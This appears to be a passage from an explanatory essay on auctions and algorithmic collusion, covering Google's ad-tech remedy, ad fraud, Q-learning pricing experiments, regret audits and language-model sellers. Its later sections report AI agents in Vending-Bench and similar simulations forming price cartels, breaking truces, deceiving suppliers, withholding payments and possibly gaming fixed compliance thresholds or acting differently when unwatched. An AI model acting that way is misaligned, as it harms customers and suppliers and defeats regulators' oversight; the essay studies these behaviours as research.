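Instead, Google must connect both AdX and DFP to Prebid, an open-source header bidding system, and AdX must send live bids to rival ad servers. The court also ordered data sharing and restricted bidding that favors Google's own products. Google has agreed to disclose how its auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The order is to apply worldwide for six years, though the government had asked for fifteen. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee it.

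In the autumn, the two sides still disagreed about deadlines, access to data and the monitor's powers. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 41-page draft judgment from October 2 that prints their competing versions in brackets. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. Brinkema had not signed the draft when Rijo reported on it on October 6. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that the government might still challenge the refusal to order a breakup.

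The draft covers only part of Google's advertising business. It leaves out search ads, mobile apps, in-stream video and DV360, a buying tool for large advertisers.

Montoya objects that Brinkema played down evidence that Google had found new ways to favor itself whenever it dropped an old policy. The spectrum auctions give this worry some support, since bidders kept retaliating after click boxes had made coded bids impossible. The European Commission reached a different conclusion from Brinkema about the same conduct, saying that only selling part of Google's services would fix the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

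Selling AdX would remove Google's reason to favor it, so nobody would need to anticipate each new way Google might do so. But a sale would take longer, and the new owner would still have a reason to charge high fees. The conduct rules can start sooner, but they work only if violations are detected. A monitor who can inspect the bids and the code could serve as the trusted third party that Vickrey suggested in 1961, which makes the dispute over the monitor's powers one of the most important in the draft.

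### Readers, honest publishers and fake clicks

The guarantees for autobidders count only the gains and losses of the advertisers and the auctioneer, but people who click on ads can also gain or lose. Suppose a fraudulent investment scheme earns 12 per click by taking an average of 20 from each person who clicks. It can outbid an honest advertiser whose clicks are worth 10, and VCG will then give the scheme the top slot at a price that reflects the losses of the advertisers it displaces but leaves out the losses of the people it defrauds.

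Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook, had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. Reuters also reported that Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud, and charged other suspected scammers higher prices. A higher price resembles a Pigouvian tax and will deter some of them. But Meta keeps the extra money from suspected scammers who still buy ads, and their victims get none of it.

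Fake clicks harm honest publishers too. Suppose a real click is worth 10 to an advertiser, a fifth of all clicks are fake, and nobody can tell which. Advertisers will then pay at most 8 per click. If competition pushes prices up to that limit, honest publishers get 8 for clicks worth 10, and fraudsters get the difference. For every 100 real clicks there are 25 fake ones, so advertisers spend 1,000 on 125 clicks at 8 each, the same as they would have spent on 100 real clicks at 10 each. A platform that takes a percentage of this spending earns the same with or without the fraud, so it has little reason to pay for policing unless advertisers can move to a rival with less fraud.

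In 2018 US prosecutors described an ad fraud scheme called 3ve that used 1.7 million infected computers to load ads on fake websites. They said it had cost businesses more than $29 million.

Other pages have real visitors but exist only to carry ads. Their owners buy cheap traffic and fill the pages with ads that score well on measures such as how long an ad stays on screen. An autobidder that optimizes for those measures will readily buy this ad space, even though visitors may hardly notice the ads. In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade group, studied $123 million of its members' spending and found that 15% went to such sites. Many advertisers and exchanges then began blocking them. The association's 2024 follow-up put the share at 6.2%, although it covered different campaigns. No auction rule had to change, because advertisers could refuse to buy the space once they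 knew where their money was going.

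## What reinforcement learners do when they compete

The guarantees for autobidders assume software that follows a known rule, such as multiplying every value by one number. A reinforcement learner starts without such a rule. It tries actions and repeats the ones that led to high rewards. Some reinforcement learning methods provably find the best policy for a single agent if the environment stays the same and the agent explores enough.

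That proof doesn't cover several learners at once, because each is part of the others' environment. Suppose seller A in the star-rating game is learning what honesty earns while seller B still acts at random. Honesty earns A an average of 2, halfway between 3 and 1. Once B settles on gaming, honesty earns A only 1, and A's earlier experience is out of date. Most experiments still use independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment and doesn't model how they learn. There is no guarantee that such agents will settle down, or that they will reach a Nash equilibrium if they do.

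### Apples and wolves

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained independent learners on two simple video games. In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only use is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million training steps, players fired often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful and removals were short.

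Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful and aggressive players and recorded the rewards each pairing earned. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, although nobody had written those payoffs into the game.

In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. Some versions of it were also prisoner's dilemmas, but larger neural networks had opposite effects in the two games. They made players more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack they made players more cooperative, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. So whether more capable learners will cooperate more depends on which behavior takes more skill, as well as on the payoffs.

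### Sellers that learned to charge more

The best-known experiment on learning sellers is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their sellers used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. Each cell *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*, with later profits counting for less. Here the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. After each round, the seller updates only the cell it just used:

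new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *π* is the profit just earned, and the last term is the highest estimate in the next situation, *s*′, multiplied by the discount factor *δ*. The learning rate *α* was 0.15 in the main experiment, and *δ* was 0.95. If a cell holds 6, the seller earns 0.3, and the highest cell in the next situation holds 6.2, the new value is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.89), or about 6.03. Sellers at first chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

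Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. Across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, two sellers reached between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment the gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. The sellers couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

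Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller responded by cutting its price too, and both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. The seller forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this pattern as learned punishment, a more forgiving version of the grim strategy. Sellers that gave little weight to future profits, or had no memory of past prices, stayed close to competitive prices, which fits that interpretation.

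With mid-range settings, the sellers took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years if prices change hourly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced learners can settle much faster, but only in some runs.

### Strategy or poor exploration?

High prices can also arise because learners miss a chance to earn more. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices among sellers with no memory, which can't punish anyone. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) called such cases "spurious" and traced them to how the sellers explored. Those sellers started by greatly overestimating what each price would earn, so each disappointing result pushed them to try another price, and they stopped once their estimates matched what they earned. When memoryless sellers experimented at random instead, they almost always settled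 at about 1.07, the lowest available price above their cost of 1, compared with a monopoly price of 2.

This defended the original result, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, have since tested it more severely. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the 2020 market, reproduced the high prices and the apparent punishments, then switched off learning and examined the strategies:

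- A forced price *increase* set off the same price war as a cut in 960 of the pairs.
- When a seller faced a grim opponent that began by cooperating, it undercut that opponent within four rounds 77% of the time, and cooperation never returned.
- A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. But the best possible plan against the partner's fixed strategy raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average.
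- When sellers from different pairs met, the price index (0 at the Nash price, 1 at the monopoly price) fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

The price wars after increases prove little by themselves, since a grim strategy can punish any departure from the agreed price, including an increase. The profitable plan is stronger evidence against a punishment scheme, because departing from the high prices shouldn't pay if punishment held them up. Most of the pairs had a fixed training budget, but in the five that trained until their strategies were stable, as in the 2020 study, departing still brought an average gain of 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but the evidence now suggests that these sellers keep prices high mostly because they stopped experimenting before they found anything better.

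Buyers pay the same either way, but the remedies differ. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning sellers that explore enough don't collude. Tests that look for punishment can miss prices that merely became fixed when sellers stopped experimenting, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025). Breaking up pairs of sellers may help only for a while. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their sellers in 2020 and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

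### Sellers that ignore their rivals

There is little evidence that many firms price with Q-learning. A more common method is to estimate from past sales how demand responds to price, then charge the price with the highest estimated profit. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies firms that do this but leave rivals' prices out of the estimate.

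Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 60 − 3*p* + *r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. The Nash price is 12 and the monopoly price is 15. If the two prices have tended to move together, a seller that looks only at its own records sees sales fall by 2 when its price rises by 1, because the rival's price also rises and some of the rival's customers switch. The seller concludes that it sells 60 − 2*p* units, and the best price on that curve is 15. Each seller then earns 450. Either could earn about 469 by charging 12.5 while the other stays at 15, but it can't learn this from its own records.

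In the model, each firm first sets random prices independently of the others, so the prices don't move together at first. If the firms' starting prices are similar and on the same side of the Nash price, the estimates push all of them in the same direction, which creates the correlation that misleads the firms. Baek and colleagues prove that firms with the same average starting price end at the monopoly price if they start below the Nash price or above the monopoly price. If they start in between, they stay where they are. The proof applies in the limit of very little initial variation and a very long horizon, but simulations based on Boston's rental market also produced prices above the Nash level.

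*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. In its model, sellers can keep experimenting and can choose whether to track their rivals' prices. If all sellers ignore their rivals but experiment persistently, prices converge to the Nash level, though the sellers lose some revenue to the constant experiments. With less experimentation, prices can settle at almost any level. Sellers that track their rivals earn more than those that don't, so each has a reason to start tracking, and the market is competitive when all of them do.

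In the example, tracking would let a seller find the price of 12.5. Competition between methods then benefits buyers, but only if sellers can easily observe rivals' prices and notice that their current method is costing them money.

### The same learners in two auctions

Auctions offer a cleaner test of how much the rules matter, because an experimenter can change the rules without changing the learners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learners bid for an item worth 1 to each. The learners could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and remembered only their estimates of each bid's value. In a single auction, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95, whether the winner pays its own bid or the second-highest.

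After a million auctions, average revenue was 0.95 under the second-price rule and 0.24 under the first-price rule. The low first-price bids moved most of the item's value from the seller to the bidders, but no value was lost, because both bidders valued the item equally.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested whether learners bid competitively in second-price auctions because honest bidding is a dominant strategy there and therefore easier to learn. They ran auctions in which the winner paid a blend of the two bids. None of the blends has a dominant strategy, but learners still bid competitively when the blend was close to the second price. Low starting bids didn't explain the difference between auction formats either, because second-price bidders that started low raised their bids again.

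The outcome seems to depend on how the winner adjusts its bid. The winner of a first-price auction saves money by lowering its bid until it is just above its rival's, while the winner of a second-price auction saves nothing by bidding less. The first-price winner's adjustment pulls both bids down whenever they differ.

When bidders were told the lowest bid that would have won, first-price revenue came close to the competitive level. Suppose both bidders bid 0.30 until one moves to 0.40 and the other follows. Each still wins half the time, but its average profit falls from 0.35 to 0.30. Without feedback, their estimates for 0.30 still reflect the higher profit it used to earn, so both drift back to it. With feedback showing that 0.30 would have lost to 0.40, each lowers its estimate for that bid. Google began giving buyers this feedback when it switched to first-price auctions.

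The size of the effect may not carry over to real advertising markets. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) limits the finding to identical Q-learners of a particular kind. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) points out that major platforms' bidding systems mostly solve a different problem, spreading a budget across many auctions. Goke and colleagues also found nothing close to a three-quarters drop in revenue after the real display auctions they studied switched to first-price rules.

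### Contracts and taxes

Rules can also let learners change each other's rewards. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let one learner propose a contract that transfers reward between learners depending on their actions. The contract binds everyone if the others accept it.

The two sellers could agree, for example, that anyone who games the rating pays the other 1.5. If only one does, that seller earns 2.5 instead of 4, and the honest seller earns 2.5 instead of 1. Honesty becomes the dominant strategy without a marketplace imposing a fine. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the learners can observe everything relevant and write detailed enough contracts, every equilibrium in which their plans stay optimal at each stage maximizes their total reward. In experiments with pollution, traffic and shared resources, learners found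 such outcomes.

The gains may be very unequal. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can demand a signing fee of almost 1, because B earns only 2 without a contract. A then ends up with nearly 4 and B with little more than 2. The contracts need an enforcer. They also maximize the reward only of those who sign, so if gaming stands for undercutting a rival's price, the same contract creates a cartel.

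*The AI Economist* (2020), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues, made the rule-setter a learner too. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while another learner adjusted their income tax. The learned taxes scored 16% higher on a combined measure of equality and productivity than taxes set by economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula. Some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax, so the rule-setter also had to learn while the behavior of others changed. In a 2025 successor, *LLM Economist*, Seth Karten and colleagues used language models as both the workers and the tax planner.

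### Learners that expect others to learn

Another approach keeps the rules and changes the learner. In 2017, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". An ordinary learner A adjusts its strategy *θ*ᴬ to raise its payoff *V*ᴬ(*θ*ᴬ, *θ*ᴮ), as if B's strategy *θ*ᴮ were fixed. A LOLA learner instead raises *V*ᴬ(*θ*ᴬ, *θ*ᴮ + Δ*θ*ᴮ), where Δ*θ*ᴮ is the change B is about to make to improve its own payoff. B's change depends on what A does, so A can steer it, which researchers call opponent shaping.

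Suppose A copies whatever B did in the previous round, a strategy called tit for tat. If B games once and then is honest again, it gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so B learns to stay honest if another round is likely enough. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA learners tended to arrive at tit for tat, while ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting.

Later shaping methods also learned to extort ordinary learners, pushing them to cooperate while the shaper took most of the gain. In work presented in 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues reported that such agents can still learn to cooperate with each other if they train against a mixture of ordinary learners and other shapers. Among sellers setting prices, though, this cooperation would again amount to a cartel.

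### Auditing for regret

A regulator could instead require every seller's pricing to meet a standard that rules this out. Roughgarden's bound uses external regret, which compares an agent with its best single fixed choice. Swap regret is stricter, because it compares the agent with how it would have done by replacing each choice with another, such as charging 10 every time it charged 12. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, call this calibrated regret and propose it as a test for collusion.

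Suppose two sellers both charge 12 on busy days and 6 on quiet days. The table shows what one of them would earn at each price if its rival's prices stayed the same.

| Price | Busy day | Quiet day | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 6 | 48 | 30 | 78 |
| 5 | 45 | 35 | 80 |

The seller earns 60 + 30 = 90, which beats every fixed price, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more on both kinds of day by cutting its price, from 12 to 10 and from 6 to 5. Those cuts would have raised its total to 105, so its calibrated regret is 15.

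A seller with low external regret can also be manipulated. Many such learners favor the price with the best average record, so they react slowly. If a high price has beaten the alternatives by 5 a round for 1,000 rounds, it can then do worse by 10 a round for 500 rounds before it loses its lead. A patient rival can help a price build up such a record and then exploit the delay.

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) constructed a market in which a rival manipulates such a learner into high prices for a substantial share of the time. Both sellers' external regret shrinks to zero, so both would pass an audit of external regret. At least one would fail an audit of calibrated regret. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their joint behavior approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller that knows its own current price would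 gain by switching to another. These two sellers both earn more than any such equilibrium allows.

Slow reactions are a problem only when these learners face a rival that uses a different kind of strategy. For competition among the learners themselves, Baek and colleagues cite a proof that a class of them converges to the Nash equilibrium in repeated price competition, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) studies a range of similar algorithms, competing both with copies of themselves and with different ones. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that deploying an algorithm is a form of commitment, and that a rival can respond by keeping its own price high. Because prices can depend on the rival's strategy in this way, an audit has to cover every seller.

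The audit needs only the seller's own records of the probability it gave each price, the price it charged and what it sold. When the seller had a one-in-five chance of charging 10 and did so, the audit counts that round's sales five times to estimate what the seller would have sold by always charging 10. The 2024 version required sellers to give every price some chance in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes the worst that the data allow about prices the seller never tried.

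The test holds rivals' prices fixed, so it avoids the dispute over Q-learning. A seller fails if it passes up profitable price cuts, whether because it expects retaliation or because it never learned that they were profitable. US courts, however, generally look for an agreement between the firms, so sellers that reach high prices without communicating may not be breaking the law.

The main loophole is that high costs can justify a high price. In the earlier example, a seller with no costs that charges 15 against a rival's 15 would earn more at 12.5. If its cost were 5 per unit, 15 would be its most profitable price. When Hartline and colleagues audited Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices, the sellers failed if the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely but passed if the auditor allowed for much higher costs. An auditor therefore has to investigate the actual costs of production,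 which the seller usually knows better than anyone else.

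## What language-model agents do in markets, and whether rules restrain them

A Q-learning seller starts with no information about markets and may need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a price. A language model's training text includes accounts of price wars and cartels, so it can reason about its rivals within a few rounds. It can also negotiate with them in plain language, and its owner can tell it not to collude. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it follows that instruction.

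### What each seller can see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a market where high prices should be hard to sustain. Two sellers offer identical goods, and the cheaper one gets every customer. If their prices are equal, they split the customers equally. Each unit costs 0.10, buyers pay at most 0.36, and sellers can choose among 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart.

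If both sellers charge two steps above cost, each earns two steps of profit on half the customers. A seller that undercut the other by one step would earn one step of profit on all the customers, which is the same total, so neither gains by undercutting. At three steps above cost, undercutting would raise a seller's profit. Competitive prices therefore run from 0.10 to 0.126, which is two steps above cost.

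Standard learning algorithms mostly ended up in that range. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them with each other and with copies of themselves, and after 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had competitive prices. The clearest exception was UCB, an algorithm that rates rarely tried prices optimistically. Two copies of it stayed near 0.34.

The researchers then made Google's Gemini 3 Flash the seller, in two arrangements that had opposite results:

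- **Full record:** The model set a price every round after reading a log of up to 100 earlier rounds, including its rival's prices. When two such sellers met, buyers got only 15% of the gains from trade.
- **Summary:** The model saw only a summary of how its own prices had performed. Every 25 or 50 rounds it gave each price a probability, and software drew prices at random from that list until the next update. When two such sellers met, buyers got 95% of the gains.

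Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a second market to find out which difference mattered. In this market, the goods differ and the cheaper seller doesn't win every customer. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the rise above the competitive price, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. The sellers that updated every 50 rounds had the same profit-focused instructions as the sellers with the full record, so the wording of the goal doesn't explain the contrast between them. An auditor who reads only a firm's instructions to its model could miss what is keeping prices high.

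But hiding prices does not reliably solve the problem. In one run, a seller with the full record faced a seller that couldn't see its rival's prices. The second seller's goods kept selling at high prices, so it followed its rival upward. The market price averaged 0.26 in the last 100 rounds, lower than the 0.356 in a run where both sellers could see each other's prices, but still about twice the top of the competitive range.

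Firms have a reason to adopt these models even where prices stay low. Against four of the standard algorithms, the summary-based seller earned 71% to 72% of the profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting them while they were still learning. Algorithms that track the rival's price did much better against language models. One priced a step or two below a model that had the full record and took 71% of the profit, and the model gave up its high price after about 200 rounds. Wu and Zeevi's theoretical result, that markets become competitive when every seller tracks its rivals, may therefore hold for some algorithms but not for pairs of language models, which use the same information to keep prices high.

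### Sellers that differ from each other

Most experiments use identical sellers, while real firms differ in their goals, data and software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these factors one at a time, beginning with the two that should, in theory, matter most.

In the star-rating game, the grim strategy could sustain cooperation if the chance of another round was at least 1/2, and a seller's patience matters in the same way. If a seller notices its rival's cheating only with probability *r*, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + *r*), which is 0.8 if the seller notices one time in four. Both sellers have to meet their thresholds, so one impatient or poorly informed seller can end the cooperation.

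The main experiments used an open model with 32 billion parameters, based on DeepSeek's R1. With two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Patient sellers were told to value the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's, and short-sighted sellers were told to ignore the future. Each row of the table averages ten runs.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
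| --- | --- | --- |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see the other's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient, one with a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

Unequal patience and unequal data both lowered prices, as the theory predicts, but a gap in model size did not. In a typical run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and gradually learned to follow. The smaller model ended up near 1.80 and the larger one at about 1.75. The difference in capability gave the sellers stable roles as leader and follower, although they took 458 rounds on average to reach agreement instead of 195.

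Keppo and colleagues understate how far larger groups price above the competitive level. They compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers, but in their demand model the competitive price falls as sellers join. With five sellers it is about 1.31, so a price of 1.51 is about 15% too high, not 3%. Adding sellers did lower prices, but the market was still not competitive with five.

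Keppo and colleagues also suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm, because the Q-learner never settled into a pattern with the language model. Whether this works depends on the algorithm. Bichler and colleagues paired Gemini with a simple rule that raises its price by a step after a sale and lowers it by a step after a round without one. From the third round on, Gemini copied the rule's price. A tie counted as a sale, so the rule kept raising its price, and both sellers reached the maximum in round 21.

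With GPT-5-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, differences between sellers mattered less. The price was 57% above the competitive level when both sellers were patient, 36% above it with unequal patience and 42% above it with unequal data. But at the highest of these prices, the sellers lost so many customers that, by the study's demand formula, each earned only about 7% more than under competition. The DeepSeek pair charged much less and earned about 47% more than under competition. So the price increase is a fairly good measure of harm to buyers but a poor measure of how skillfully sellers collude.

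### A written ban and an enforced penalty

Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The average price for two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. Buyers benefit, but sellers earn only about a tenth of their competitive profit, so few firms would choose such an instruction.

*Institutional AI* tested the same model under a longer written ban and got the opposite result. On a collusion scale from 0 to 4, pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms scored 2.93 without the ban and 3.60 with it. The type of market may explain the difference. A seller that only sets a price can obey by lowering that price, but the firms in *Institutional AI* had a subtler way to collude.

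Two firms decided how much to make of two products. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. A product's price was 100 minus half its total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price is 63.33, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Dividing the market this way raises prices, but a firm may see it as sensible specialization.

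Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market 90 times under each of three regimes, with pairs drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One regime banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting supply. Under that ban, severe collusion fell only from 50% of runs to 44.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In the third regime, a simple program with fixed thresholds checked the firms' output after every round. It looked for four signs of collusion: sudden moves in the same direction, output that stayed unusually similar across firms, a product dominated by one firm, and a firm concentrating on one product. Penalties then rose in steps:

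- A warning had no cost but put the firm under review.
- A fine took 35% of the round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200.
- A suspension forced the firm to produce nothing for several rounds.

After two clean rounds, a firm earned a credit that reduced the fine. Every round, each firm also received a notice with its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

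Such a fine deters firms only if detection is likely enough, as with the two sellers and their fake reviews. Dividing the market gains a firm about 356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so it deters only if the chance of being fined is above roughly 56%. With a 100% fine, that threshold falls to about 20%.

Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs, and the average score fell in all six combinations of models. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Almost a quarter of the runs still ended with strong or severe collusion.

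It is less clear that buyers gained. The scale measures how firms divide production, not what customers pay. In the 2024 experiment that this one replicates, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If one firm's split mirrors the other's, the price is 57.50, which is lower than in the Nash equilibrium but would still count as severe collusion on the scale. The program also based its penalties on the same kinds of measure that were later used to score the runs, and its notices advised firms to diversify. The results therefore show that the fines changed the behavior they targeted, which the ban failed to do, but not that the fines lowered prices.

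The conditions also favored the rule-setter. There were only two firms, they couldn't send each other messages, and the program had exact data on how much each produced. It also had the competitive outcome to compare against, which an auditor of real sellers usually wouldn't have.

### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gives its agents much more freedom. In its *Vending-Bench 2* test, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, trying to finish with as much money as possible. It has to find suppliers, negotiate and deal with complaints. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, and customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine.

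An early winner, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, formed a price cartel in the Arena, as Futurism reported. Later models behaved very differently from one another:

| 2026 | Models | Collusion in the Arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 refused |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | The models agreed on prices, then broke 11, 2 and 1 truces respectively |
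| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

The June comparison comes from only five games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds results from the company's other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails that proposed coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's, so email volume explains only part of the difference.

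Some of the agents knew they were doing something wrong. Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as unethical and illegal, then later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognized that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but still proposed price floors and a division of products, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

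The July cartels were unstable. Reece (2026), summarizing a TechCrunch report, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them all $1.50, then immediately charged $2.14. If three sellers split 300 sales equally at $2.15, each would make a $65 profit, but a seller that took all 300 at $2.14 would make $192.

Training agents to keep their promises without also training them to refuse to join cartels could leave customers worse off, because their cartels would last longer.

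Collusion also didn't seem necessary for success. Fable 5 started every cartel in June and still finished last. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. These three models had stopped cheating customers through cartels, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that they all deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

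### Rules, training and more capable agents

Rule-setters can change what sellers see and the penalties for misconduct, while developers can change how an agent behaves under whatever rules apply. The Arena is good evidence that training matters, because GPT-5.5 refused to join cartels that Opus 4.8 joined under identical rules.

But training has not been a dependable safeguard. GPT-5.5 refused to collude, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cartel in order to betray it, and GPT-6 Sol did neither. Anthropic's models varied as much from one release to the next. A firm that updates its pricing agent could therefore change its conduct unintentionally. The developers' tests may not catch this. TechFeed reports that Anthropic assessed Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models, days before Andon Labs described the 11 broken truces and false claims to suppliers.

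A model's reasons for behaving well affect how far its good behavior extends. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that when Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so out of fear of punishment. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics and integrity. An agent that holds back only out of fear needs rules it expects to be enforced, so training that instills only this fear can't replace enforcement. A more capable agent would probably also be better at judging when nobody is watching.

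Good conduct may also cost money. Opus 4.8 colluded less than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, but it also earned less. Andon Labs attributes the lower earnings to incompetence rather than honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty. If honesty had been the cause, firms would have a reason to choose less scrupulous agents, as Hendrycks predicts. GPT-6 Sol's wins suggest that a model can do well without cartels, but it did not pay for some of its goods, so it is unclear whether it could have done as well honestly.

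These results show no clear trend with capability. In the Arena, the newest models colluded less than those from June and July, and in Keppo and colleagues' experiments a mismatch in model size made little difference. There is some evidence that limiting data weakens a cartel less when the models are more capable. Hiding one seller's view of its rival removed about two-thirds of the price lift with the DeepSeek model but only about a quarter with GPT-5-mini. However, this compares only two models, which differ in much more than capability.

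The test of monitored penalties in *Institutional AI* was easier, because it used small, fast models that weren't trying to defeat the rules. The paper's program can restore a firm's good standing once a concentration index is 0.65 or lower. On that measure alone, one firm could keep up to 77% of a product's sales, compared with 64% in the Nash equilibrium. An agent that worked this out could divide much of the market and still look compliant. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds and recommend testing the rules against agents that try to.

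### Whether simulated sellers behave like real ones

A skeptic can object that the agents' behavior in a simulation doesn't show how they would run a real business. Their instructions rewarded profit, no real customer lost anything, and the models often identified the setting as simulated. Fable 5, for example, considered withholding a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

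In *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon Labs' co-founder replies that people reliably tell games from real life, while it is less clear that models do. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish that a model that cheats in the Arena would cheat in a real shop.

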